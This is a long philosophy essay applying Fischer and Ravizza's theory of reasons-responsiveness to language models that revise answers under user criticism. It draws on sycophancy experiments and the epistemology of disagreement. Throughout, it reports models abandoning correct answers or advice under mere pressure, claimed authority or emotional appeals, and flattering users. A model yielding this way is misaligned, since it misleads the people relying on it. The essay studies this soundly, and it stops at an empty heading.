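# Reasons-responsiveness in language models that revise under criticism

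## Fischer and Ravizza's account and how a model revises

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise considerations for and against an action and to act on them. Some philosophers of free will hold that it is the kind of control moral responsibility requires. The most influential version of this view comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their account is about human beings, but a related question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models often change an answer or a moral judgment when a user objects to it, and the question is whether the change depends on how good the user's reasons are or only on the fact that the user objected.

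Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother lent her $2,000 three years ago, that they put nothing in writing, and that he seems to have forgotten. She asks whether she should bring it up. The model answers that she should, because she owes the money whether or not he remembers it. She writes back, "No, that's wrong. Families don't work like that." The model then apologizes, tells her she has made an important point, and advises her to let the matter rest, since a reminder might make things awkward.

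That reversal would be a response to reasons only if her message contained something that bears on whether she should speak up, and if that consideration moved the model. "Families don't work like that" perhaps hints at a weak consideration, that relatives who keep accounts with each other can fall out. The model's response would also have to depend on how good the consideration was. If she had added that her brother told her last Christmas to treat the loan as a gift, the debt would be gone and the new advice would be right. If she had written only "Are you sure?", nothing relevant would have changed. If the model would have reversed itself just as readily in all these cases, its advice might still sometimes agree with a good reason, but only by luck. Philosophers distinguish acting for a reason from acting merely in accordance with one, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists a failure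 to act for reasons among the grounds on which sceptics deny that current AI systems are moral agents.

The transcript alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. We would also need to know what the model would have written if the woman had written something else. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is largely about which facts of this kind matter.

### Control in the process that produces the action

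On an older view, people are responsible for an act only if they had the power to do otherwise. If causal determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one course of events, and it may be that nobody has that power. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, ask whether lacking it would make us no different from "mere brutes or fancy machines". They think it would not, and their main support is an example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own.

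Critics ask how Black can tell in advance what Jones will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry sets out the resulting dilemma. If an early sign causally guarantees Jones's choice, the example assumes determinism, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will refuse to call Jones responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his choice, Jones may have had an alternative. Frankfurt later restated his point more modestly, saying that what makes an action unavoidable need not be what brings it about. Fischer and Ravizza build on this version.

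Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses the example of a car to distinguish two kinds of control. A driver steers to the right and the car goes right. Unknown to the driver, the steering has a fault, and the car would have gone right even if the driver had tried to turn elsewhere. The driver lacks "regulative control", the power to make the car go somewhere else, but still guides it as anyone would guide a sound car, which Fischer calls "guidance control". He holds that responsibility requires no more control than this.

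This case poses a problem for explaining control as responsiveness to reasons. Responsiveness seems to mean that the agent would act differently if the reasons were different, and with Black in the background Jones would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Frank Zappa, who is playing the banjo while a demon stands by to make him continue if he wavers. If Jimi Hendrix asked him to play electric guitar instead, Zappa would find the request compelling, but the demon would make him keep playing the banjo. Fischer's solution is to assess the process that actually produced the playing, rather than Zappa in his circumstances. That process was Zappa's ordinary deliberation, since the demon never intervened. Without the demon, the same deliberation would lead Zappa to switch to guitar if Hendrix asked. So the process responds to reasons even though Zappa could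 not have stopped playing the banjo with the demon there.

Fischer and Ravizza call this process the mechanism. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) explains that by "mechanism" he means roughly "way". He has no explicit rule for telling one mechanism from another and relies on clear cases, such as the difference between ordinary deliberation and deliberation under direct stimulation of the brain.

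In the same essay, Fischer gives another motive for the approach. He thinks our status as responsible agents should not depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature carry probabilities of 100 per cent or 99 per cent. On his view, a process may respond to reasons or fail to, whether it is deterministic or partly random. Pointing out that a language model is only a calculation with some randomness added at the end therefore does not by itself settle whether it responds to reasons.

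### Guidance control, and how much responsiveness it needs

*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) gives the standard definition, on which an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the mechanism that produces the action is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism must be the agent's own because a hypnotist or a hidden electrode could install a perfectly responsive process in somebody, and we would hesitate to blame that person for the results. Fischer and Ravizza hold that agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. Guidance control is only the control part of responsibility, which also has a separate knowledge condition that excuses someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect.

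The remaining term is "moderately", which Fischer and Ravizza settled on after rejecting a stricter standard and a laxer one. Both rejected standards depend on what the agent would do if the reasons were different but the kind of mechanism that actually operated stayed the same.

Under *strong* reasons-responsiveness, whenever the mechanism operated and there was a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, and choose and act accordingly. To apply the test, Fischer looks at the scenario most like the actual one in which such a reason exists. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on the theory and autism, illustrates the problem with this standard using a weak-willed shoplifter. His desire for the goods is not overwhelming, and he knows that stealing is wrong, but he steals anyway. He lacks strong responsiveness because he recognised a sufficient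 reason not to steal and did not act on it. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, neither he nor anyone else who knowingly does wrong would be responsible for it, which is absurd, since these are the people we blame most confidently.

*Weak* reasons-responsiveness requires much less. There need only be one possible scenario, with the same laws of nature, in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The weak-willed shoplifter meets this condition, since he would presumably not have stolen if a policeman had been standing beside him. But the condition also admits people it should exclude. The same paper describes a shoplifter who would hold back only if a sulky teenager were reading *Ham on Rye*, a novel by Charles Bukowski, in the café next door. He would treat the teenager's reading, and nothing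 else, as a reason not to steal, yet he counts as weakly responsive because one scenario is enough. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

The scenarios must form a coherent pattern, so asking for more of them is not enough. The philosopher McKenna credits Fischer and Ravizza with the observation that a person whose willingness to help a man depends on his Yankees cap would be no saner if a Beatles song or a smell of garlic could sway her too.

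In the case of the woman and her loan, the strong standard would disqualify a model that failed even once to give way to a good objection, and no human adviser would meet that standard either. The weak standard would accept a model that appropriately reversed its advice just once, however erratically it behaved in every other conversation.

### Moderate reasons-responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza take a position between the two by splitting responsiveness into recognising reasons and acting on them, and setting a different standard for each. They argue that the standard for recognition should be stricter. In Todd and Tognazzini's formulation, a mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if and only if it is at least *regularly receptive* to reasons, some of them moral, and at least *weakly reactive* to reasons, which need not be moral.

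A kind of mechanism is **regularly receptive** if and only if:

1. there are possible scenarios in which sufficient reason to do otherwise exists, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises that reason; and
2. these scenarios make up an understandable pattern of recognition.

It is **weakly reactive** if and only if there is at least one possible scenario in which:

1. sufficient reason to do otherwise exists;
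2. the same kind of mechanism operates;
3. the agent recognises the reason; and
4. the agent, for that reason, chooses and does otherwise.

Todd and Tognazzini explain the pattern clause with a concert ticket. You buy a seat at the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. If the seat had cost $5 million, you would have recognized the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it, which satisfies the first clause of receptivity. Now suppose you would not have recognized this at $6 million. Without some further explanation, anyone who understands why $5 million is too much would also see that $6 million is too much, so your recognition at $5 million starts to look like an accident. You fail the pattern clause, and on Fischer and Ravizza's account you are not responsible even for the $50 purchase.

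The loan has the same structure. If a brother's remark at Christmas that the money was a gift is enough to cancel the debt, so is a signed letter from him saying the same thing. A model that changed its advice when it heard of the remark but not when it heard of the letter would resemble the buyer who balks at five million but not at six.

The account requires both receptivity and reactivity because a person can recognize a reason without acting on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement, a dancer called Matilda learns that her mother has had a serious accident and keeps waltzing, while admitting that she ought to stop. She is receptive to the reason but does not react to it. She may still have guidance control, provided that she would stop for some other reasons and that the reasons she responds to form a coherent set. A single case of reacting is enough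 because Fischer and Ravizza think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. They do not say the same of receptivity, since someone may recognize one reason and fail to recognize another.

Todd and Tognazzini think this account leaves a gap. Their character Tony can recognise other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours, and he slaps you to amuse a friend. His mechanism is receptive in nearly every case and reactive in many, so it seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, although he could not have recognised the one reason that mattered. If Fischer and Ravizza answer that this blind spot makes his pattern of recognition too irregular, then Tony is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to. One repair Todd and Tognazzini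 consider is to also require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason. The objection applies to models in much the same way. A model might take account of sound criticism in general but be unable to take account of the kind of reason a particular user has offered, and a good average across criticisms would hide this.

### What a revision is in a language model

To apply any of this, one needs to know what happens when a model "changes its mind". A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer settles in training. Given a stretch of text, the program uses the weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It then samples: it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

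P(reply) = P(token 1 | text) × P(token 2 | text, token 1) × P(token 3 | text, tokens 1 and 2) × …

When the woman sends her objection, the chat software assembles a single text containing the developer's instructions, her question, the model's first answer and the objection, and the model continues it. The criticism affects the reply as part of "text" on the right-hand side, while the weights stay the same. Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply. The same loop produces this reasoning, and the reply then depends on it too.

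Unlike a person, who may keep a new opinion after losing an argument, the model retains nothing from the conversation. If the woman asks her question again in a new conversation, the weights are the same and the objection is missing, so the model will most likely tell her again to speak up. Products with a memory feature save notes and insert them into later conversations, but this only changes the text the model reads. Lasting change requires a developer to train the model further, which may happen months later or not at all.

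The model receives its first answer back as text. For example, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tests persuasion with a prompt that restates the ethical scenario, quotes the model's initial judgment, adds "this additional perspective", and asks whether the judgment is now the same, modified or reversed. The stated reason for quoting the initial judgment is to keep the model from "forgetting" its earlier position, though a human adviser would rarely need to reread an opinion they had just given.

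Persuasion can also build up, because every turn lengthens the text. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes a test of multi-turn persuasion on moral dilemmas. The researchers had AI models write 600 dilemmas, with instructions to avoid an obviously correct option, and selected 60. This design is better suited to testing whether views change than whether they change for good reasons, since it is hard to say which way a good reason should push in a dilemma without a clear answer.

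We also need to identify the action being assessed. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that if a language model makes choices at all, it makes them in generating text, or more pedantically in generating each token, so it could at most be responsible for particular sequences and not for broader patterns of harm. This restriction matters little for a model that revises under criticism, because the action to assess is a single reply that withdraws the earlier advice.

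### Replaying the conversation

Fischer and Ravizza's clauses all concern possible scenarios, and for human beings most of these can only be imagined. Nobody can return Jones to the moment before his decision and give him a different reason. Fischer and Ravizza suggest using an imaginary interview to judge whether a person's pattern of recognizing reasons makes sense.

An experimenter can run many of the scenarios with a language model by saving the text up to the point where the user objects, replacing the objection with a different one and letting the model continue. The weights and the question stay the same, and the model has no memory of the previous run. The prompt from *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* already has a slot for an additional perspective, which the experimenter can fill with a strong argument, a weak one or a bare "I disagree".

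Because the program samples its replies, the same text can produce a reversal on one run and a refusal on the next, so each version needs many runs to measure how often each objection produces a reversal. In an invented example, two models both backed down in the original conversation about the loan. Over a hundred replays with the bare objection, model A backs down 85 times and model B 10 times. When the objection adds that the brother called the money a gift, both back down 95 times. The original transcripts looked alike, but only model B's advice depends much on whether the woman has a reason. Sampling also shows why the last clause of weak reactivity includes the words "for that reason". A model that samples its replies will sometimes reverse itself by chance after a good argument, and such a reversal should not count.

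Replay holds the weights and the earlier text fixed, but it may not hold fixed the kind of mechanism, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, because a model might handle a calm argument and an angry one through quite different internal processes. A company may also update the model or its hidden instructions between runs, which would invalidate the comparison.

A difference between two runs also doesn't show why the model's answer changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered accounts of personal conflicts and checked whether a model's verdict on the narrator changed. Some alterations affected only surface details or the point of view, so one could reasonably expect the verdict to hold. Others added appeals, such as the narrator condemning herself, admitting to a pattern of such behaviour, or reporting that other people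 took a side. When verdicts changed after these, the change could reflect "reasonable responsiveness to added evidence or susceptibility to rhetorical framing". An admission that one has done the same thing before is evidence about one's conduct. Self-reproach is harder to classify. The models tended to treat it as honest disclosure that called for more blame, whereas they responded to self-justification with scepticism, and it backfired. A sensible human reader might do the same, or might notice that conscientious people reproach themselves over minor things.

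### Sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tends to agree with a user more than the user's reasons or evidence warrant. A model that drops a wrong answer after seeing a user's sound proof is therefore not being sycophantic, even though it now agrees with the user. A model can also reach a correct answer through sycophancy, if the user who pushed it happened to be right.

Experiments show why the distinction is needed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models switched to the user's side more often when their first answer had been wrong, and suggests that they are easier to sway where they lack confidence. But a fair number of the switches abandoned a correct answer, and appeals to authority produced more switching whether the first answer was right or wrong, which makes it harder to read the pattern as even a rough sensitivity to reasons. Having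 the models reason in writing before answering reduced the problem and protected correct answers more than incorrect ones.

The same ambiguity arises with moral questions. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models that judge images together with text, in which a follow-up message contradicted the model's first verdict. The contradiction lowered every model's accuracy on the *Moralise* question set. It often raised accuracy on *MM-MoralBench*, though most models still got fewer than half the answers right. Such a gain can occur whatever the objection contains, because a model that gets most yes-or-no questions wrong will become more accurate if it reverses its answer whenever it is contradicted.

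## Reasons and pressure in a critic's message

Most objections combine reasons that bear on the answer with pressure to change it. Suppose the woman with the unpaid loan had sent a longer reply: "No, you're wrong. I've been a family mediator for fifteen years. My brother told our mother last spring that he never expected to see the money again, and a lender can forgive a debt without putting it in writing. I can't believe I have to explain this." She disagrees, claims professional experience, and shows some irritation. She also offers two grounds: her brother's remark, which the model cannot check, and the point about forgiving debts, which it can. Any of these might lead a model to revise its answer, but they are reasons to do so under different conditions.

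### The parts of the message

The model can check the critic's claim that a lender can forgive a debt without putting it in writing. Given what the model knows about debts and promises, the claim is true as a moral matter. The model can also check whether the claim supports her conclusion, which it does less well than it seems to. People often say they never expect to see their money again when they still resent the debt, so the brother may not have forgiven anything. A checkable claim is a reason to the extent that it is true and relevant, regardless of the critic's profession or tone.

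Small models can abandon a correct answer even when the critic's message includes evidence for it. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) sent three small models messages that asserted a false answer to a factual question and also contained a verified passage supporting the true one. The models had answered correctly at first, but only 22 of 115 replies were still correct afterwards.

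The model cannot check the woman's claim about what her brother told their mother, though this is the most important part of her message. Refusing to consider the claim would be odd, since the model accepted the loan, the amount and the missing paperwork on her word. How strong a reason the claim gives depends on how likely it is to be true, which depends on whether she is in a position to know and whether she gains by saying it. She probably knows what her brother told their mother, but she stands to keep $2,000, and she mentioned the remark only after getting an answer she disliked. A sensible adviser might reply that the debt is gone if he meant to forgive it, and that she could ask him.

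The critic's fifteen years as a mediator are a reason if they make her more likely to be right about the question at hand. Mediators know a good deal about how relatives fall out over money, but that doesn't tell them whether this brother forgave this loan. Her claim to be a mediator may also be false, since anyone can type it.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models could answer, added a statement endorsing a wrong option, and varied only its supposed source. The models followed the statement more often when the source was said to have a better record of accuracy. They followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than the user's own belief. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, so seeking the user's approval is probably not the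 main explanation.

This is roughly how a model would behave if it treated a source's reliability as a reason. But the only evidence of reliability was a sentence in the prompt, which a liar could also write. Models that resisted users more also tended to resist better sources more. On a mixture of true and false suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 is much firmer, but it distinguishes less between an unsupported user and a credible source.

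A complaint about having to explain is pressure, as are capital letters or a third repetition. But wording can also carry information. Someone who writes "I might be misremembering" indicates how sure she is, and hesitant people may be wrong more often than confident ones. A rough test is to restate the message in plain prose, keeping everything that bears on the answer, and to count whatever is left out as pressure.

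### Whether disagreement alone is a reason

There is a good argument that the remaining message, "No, you're wrong," is only pressure. Whether she should speak up depends on facts about the loan, the brother and what passed between them, and her "no" adds nothing to these. If the model weighed them properly the first time, they still support the same answer after her objection.

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) defends a version of this view for *epistemic peers*, people who are equally familiar with the evidence and equal in intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He argues that once he has thoroughly scrutinised the evidence, a peer's disagreement alone does not make it irrational for him to keep his belief. He is arguing against the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that when two judgments conflict there must be an error somewhere.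 Sidgwick held that someone with no more reason to suspect the other person's judgment than his own should end in "a state of neutrality".

Kelly accepts that we should often defer to people who have more evidence, have examined it more carefully or are less biased. A chatbot and its user are rarely peers in his sense. For example, the woman knows her brother, but the model was trained on far more text about debts. A model that answered in one pass, without any written reasoning, has probably not examined the evidence thoroughly.

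The main reply to the argument is that an objection can be evidence about an answer without containing any argument, much as a smoke alarm can be evidence of a fire. What matters is whether people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right on some kind of question, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones draw 8 objections and the 20 wrong ones draw 12. So an answer that has drawn an objection is right in 8 cases out of 20:

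P(right | objection) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users object to 8 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. When a user objects, the model's confidence in that answer should fall from 80% to 40%, even if the user gives no argument. The lack of an objection is also evidence, since 72 of the 80 unchallenged answers, or 90%, are right. If users instead object to 30% of all answers, whether right or wrong, they object to 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones. An answer that draws an objection is then still 80% likely to be right, so the objection is only pressure and the model's confidence should not change.

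This calculation follows a rule from the philosopher Adam Elga, which Wilson quotes in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*. When you find that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the issue through, to being right if such a disagreement arose. If the adviser is a peer, this means giving her conclusion the same weight as your own, and Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that denying this leads to absurdity. The users in the example need not be peers, as long as they are six times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one.

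If a model's confidence in its original answer falls to 40%, it has reason to check the answer again but not yet to concede. If users who object to a wrong answer name the right one only half the time, the critic's answer is 30% likely to be right, so the original is still more likely. How sure the model should be after an objection also depends on how sure it was before. A model that is 99% sure of the capital of France should still be about 94% sure after the same objection.

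A repeated objection from the same person adds almost no new evidence, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not she is right. If a second user objected independently, the model's confidence should drop from 40% to 10%.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give a peer's disagreement. In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, Kelly (2010) defends a Total Evidence View, on which the rational response depends on both the original evidence and what others think of it. He objects that splitting the difference ignores which of the two people assessed the evidence correctly. Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends moving towards a peer's view against critics who had declared the position hopeless. Part of the dispute concerns *higher-order evidence*, roughly evidence about how well one has handled one's evidence. Chen and Worsnip,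 in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, examine whether disagreement is a case of it. The choice between these views may matter little for a model that can recheck its answer, since all of them should give weight to a careful recheck. If the model cannot recheck, it has little evidence beyond how often such critics are right.

A model may reach the right probability for the wrong reason. *BASIL* (2025) compares how far models revise with how far Bayes' rule, the formula used above, implies they should. When models revised too little, added social pressure almost always brought them closer to the correct figure. The paper treats this as an accident that hides poor reasoning. In the example, a stubborn model might drop only to 70% after an informative objection, then to 45% because the user was rude. The second drop would bring it closer to the correct 40%, even though the user's rudeness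 gave it no reason to revise.

### When the criticism is moral

The calculation requires a record of which answers were wrong, and for many moral questions there is no record that all sides would accept. Kelly distinguishes whether one's belief is correct from whether there is any fact to be right about. He sets the second question aside and assumes there is a fact, as there is about whether Truman dropped the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. Some moral philosophers argue from persistent disagreement that there are no moral facts. If they are right, it makes no sense to say that users object to 60% of wrong moral answers.

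People who disagree about how much relatives owe each other can still distinguish reasons from pressure. They can agree that turning the loan into a gift would cancel the debt and that the sister's irritation would not. An experimenter can therefore look for the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require by changing considerations that clearly count one way, without first deciding the whole case.

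Moral critics also tend to have a stake in the answer. If users object to advice because it is unwelcome, and sound advice is unwelcome about as often as unsound advice, their objections are weak evidence that the advice is unsound. The woman with the loan may be in this position.

Sometimes, though, an objection counts because the critic has a stake in the matter. Suppose a man asks whether he may go on calling a colleague by a nickname, and the model answers that it sounds harmless. The colleague then takes the keyboard and writes, "I object. I hate it." Whether a nickname is harmless depends partly on whether the person minds, so her objection is part of what makes the model's answer wrong, as well as evidence that it is wrong. The same message from a stranger would give the model much less reason to revise its answer.

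An objection from the affected person is not always decisive, since an embezzler may sincerely object when a colleague reports him. The moral weight of an objection also depends on whether the speaker is who they claim to be, which the model cannot check.

Feelings can also be relevant or irrelevant to a judgment. The colleague's distress bears on whether the man should stop, but his own need for reassurance does not. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested this kind of difference in *SyPS*, using posts by people who had asked an online forum whether they behaved badly and been judged in the wrong. They gave nine open-weight models the same posts with different opening lines. A plea for validation made the models side with the writer 15.3 percentage points more often, and an expression of distress 5.2 points more often. An instruction to judge independently lowered the rate by 4.2 points.

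The models' reaction to the plea looks like a response to pressure, because the events in the post were the same each time and wanting reassurance about them is not evidence of having behaved well. This holds even if the forum's verdict on the writer was wrong. The models had not yet given an answer, however, so they were not revising one.

### Experiments that change the pressure

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, varied the pressure on eight models from eight developers, all with written reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with one of 200 questions. The user then pushed a particular answer three times, in fixed wording that grew more direct. If the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one. In the plain condition, the user wrote nothing else. In twelve other conditions, the user began each push with a short lead-in,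 which used a fallacy in eight conditions and an emotion in four. Two other models judged whether the last reply endorsed the user's answer. The adoption rate is the share of conversations in which it did, excluding those in which the model had endorsed that answer from the start.

Plain repetition won 15.0% adoption. Fallacious leads averaged 12.9% and emotional leads 13.2%. The rates for the individual leads vary more:

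| What came before the push | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Everyone the user has asked agrees | 17.4% |
| The user has spent months acting on the answer | 16.5% |
| The user has studied the area for twenty years | 15.9% |
| Nothing (plain repetition) | 15.0% |
| The user feels hopeless | 14.9% |
| The user's anxiety turns to relief | 13.6% |
| The model supposedly agreed earlier | 13.1% |
| The user feels joyful | 12.8% |
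| Twenty years of study, plus an ultimatum | 11.7% |
| The user's joy turns to despair | 11.6% |
| The point is supposedly already established | 10.4% |
| It must be true because the user's plans depend on it | 9.2% |
| Ultimatum: agree, or you don't care about helping | 9.1% |

On average, adding a fallacy or an emotion was slightly less effective than repetition alone, but the ultimatum led to adoption only about half as often as the appeal to popularity. Some leads also contain more than pressure, since twenty years of study or agreement from everyone the user has asked would be evidence if true. These are two of the three leads that beat plain repetition, but their advantage is at most 2.4 points, with about 1,430 conversations per condition, so it may be chance. The ultimatum's shortfall of about six points is harder to explain by chance.

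The kind of question mattered far more. Models conceded well-known facts in 1.3% of conversations. For logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues computed the smallest number of clues that would refute the user's answer. Models adopted that answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16. On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% about puzzles they could not. Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort, and neither conceded on any puzzle.

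This fits the earlier calculation in one respect, since an objection should count more when the model has less reason to trust its own answer. But it doesn't show that the models gave the objections the right weight. They had no information about how often such users were right, and on these puzzles the user was always wrong.

More than half of the concessions came from questions about personal choices, such as whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk. These questions made up about 9% of the conversations analyzed, and models endorsed the user's option in 77.0% of them. But if someone asks for advice about her evening and then insists on the bath, her preference is a reason to recommend it. Much of the 15.0% may therefore be reasonable agreement.

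Of the concessions that stood at the end of the conversation, 84.0% first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. A model that treated disagreement as evidence would show this pattern, because the first objection carries most of the information, but so would a model that gives in either at once or not at all.

Dutta and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about wording. They wrote twelve one-message challenges and compared each with a blunt contradiction, in which they called the model's answer incorrect, gave a false one and asked the model to answer again. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in two different phrasings. The table gives each challenge's concession rate minus the blunt contradiction's, in percentage points. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

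| Model | Questions | Average | Weakest challenge | Strongest challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 | −22.2 | +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 | −35.1 | −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 23 | −29.0 | −43.5 | −4.3 |

Part of the conflict comes from comparing averages in one experiment with extremes in the other. On average, the twelve challenges produced fewer concessions than the blunt contradiction, just as the added leads produced fewer than plain repetition. Yang and colleagues' statistical analysis assigned almost no importance to pressure, but it grouped pressure into plain, fallacious and emotional, so it could not detect a difference between two fallacies. The extremes in the smaller experiment also rest on few cases. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the gap between the weakest and strongest challenge is eleven questions.

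Another difference is that Yang and colleagues kept the wording of the push the same and added text before it, whereas Dutta and colleagues replaced the whole message. The twelve challenges in the Dutta study range from "I might be misremembering" to an appeal to an official source. An official source is stronger evidence than a hazy memory, so a model that conceded less often to the hazy memory would be responding partly to a difference in reasons. The challenges therefore do not isolate the effect of pressure.

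Differences in the models and questions probably explain much of the rest. All of Dutta and colleagues' questions concerned facts, and the large models in the other experiment almost never conceded well-known facts, so wording could have little effect on them. Small models had more room to change. In a longer test with up to four messages of mounting pressure, Llama 3.2 3B conceded 95.8% of the facts it had known, while six larger models conceded between 4.0% and 21.6% on a separate set of questions. But many of the facts were also more obscure than the capital of France, and neither experiment tested its messages on the other's models, so the results cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions.

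*Knowledge After Collapse* includes a cleaner test of pressure that kept the criticism's content the same and changed only its arrangement. The user contradicted the model, claimed to be certain, insisted, and cited a trusted reference, either one step at a time over four messages or all together in the last message. The assistant's replies before the last message were scripted. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer in 46.4% of cases when the steps came one at a time and in 19.1% when they came together. The DeepSeek model showed almost no difference, and Llama's smaller difference could have been due to chance.

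## Recognising sound criticism (receptivity)

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, whenever a question had a right answer, users pushed a wrong one. A model could therefore have earned a perfect score by never changing its answer. That model would not meet the receptivity requirement, because it would show no sign that it could recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise. To test for receptivity, an experimenter needs critics who are sometimes right. Even then, the experimenter sees only whether the model concedes, and has to infer whether it recognised a reason to.

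### Inferring recognition from behaviour

That inference can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the woman with the unpaid loan objects that her brother told her to treat the money as a gift. One model might withdraw its advice only because it does so whenever anyone objects. Another might keep telling her to speak up, even though something in its processing has registered that a gift cancels the debt. Matilda, the dancer who keeps waltzing after hearing of her mother's accident, also recognises a reason that her behaviour doesn't reflect. We can ask Matilda whether she recognises it, but asking a model is less informative, because a model that gives in to everybody will probably also tell everybody that they have made an important point.

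Researchers can sometimes find information inside a model that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the answers of six open-weight models with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. One task was to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, several models handled the negated statements badly, although the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. Post-training corrected the answers. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average, and the probes again found information that the answers didn't reflect.

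A model's refusal to concede is only weak evidence that it failed to recognise a reason, but a successful probe doesn't establish that it recognised one. The probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, whereas recognising a reason means treating it as counting in favour of a different answer. If a fact would make no difference to the model's reply under any circumstances, it is hard to see how the model recognises it as a reason. The model's behaviour across many cases is better evidence, and probes can help with cases where it seems to miss a reason.

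### A model that concedes to everyone

Fischer and Ravizza's clauses for receptivity and reactivity cover only scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise. When a critic is right, there is sufficient reason to revise, and a model that adopts whatever answer a critic urges will revise. If we count revising as a sign of recognition, this model recognises sufficient reason in every such scenario. On the same reading it is also weakly reactive, since weak reactivity requires only one such revision. The clauses don't cover its concessions to wrong critics, because in those scenarios there is no sufficient reason to revise.

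The concert ticket example has the same loophole. Suppose a man buys the seat at $50 but would have refused it at any other price. He would rightly have refused to pay $5 million or $6 million. He would also have refused to pay five cents, but the clauses do not cover that case.

One could reply that the word "understandable" already excludes the man who balks at five cents. Todd and Tognazzini take the pattern clause to cover both the situations in which the agent would recognise sufficient reason and those in which he would not. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson 2012) quotes two other formulations from Fischer and Ravizza's book. The pattern has to make sense to a third party who understands the agent's values and beliefs, and it has to be an "appropriate pattern of reasons-recognition". Coates and Swenson discuss a buyer much like the one with the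 $6 million ticket and conclude that he seems not to grasp the significance of the price. We could say the same of the man who balks at five cents.

The reply gets the aim of the theory right, but the wording doesn't quite achieve that aim. When Todd and Tognazzini's buyer fails to recognise a reason, as with the $6 million ticket, the reason still exists. And if a shop assistant cares most about pleasing customers, a third party who knows this will understand why she agrees with all of them. The meaning of "recognise" excludes her. Nobody recognises a friend in a crowd by greeting every passer-by, and if she would have agreed just as readily without a good reason, she did not recognise one when she agreed. She therefore fails the first clause as well as the second.

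This rescues the definition, but the scenarios it lists are not enough to apply it. To learn whether a model that conceded to a right critic recognised the criticism as sound, we also have to know what the model does when the critic is wrong. The universal conceder would score perfectly in an experiment that reports only the correction rate, the share of wrong answers a model gives up for the right one when challenged. The measure should also allow for degrees. Coates and Swenson argue that patterns of recognition can be more or less intelligible, and they use this to explain why young adolescents seem less responsible than adults.

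### Sensitivity and bias

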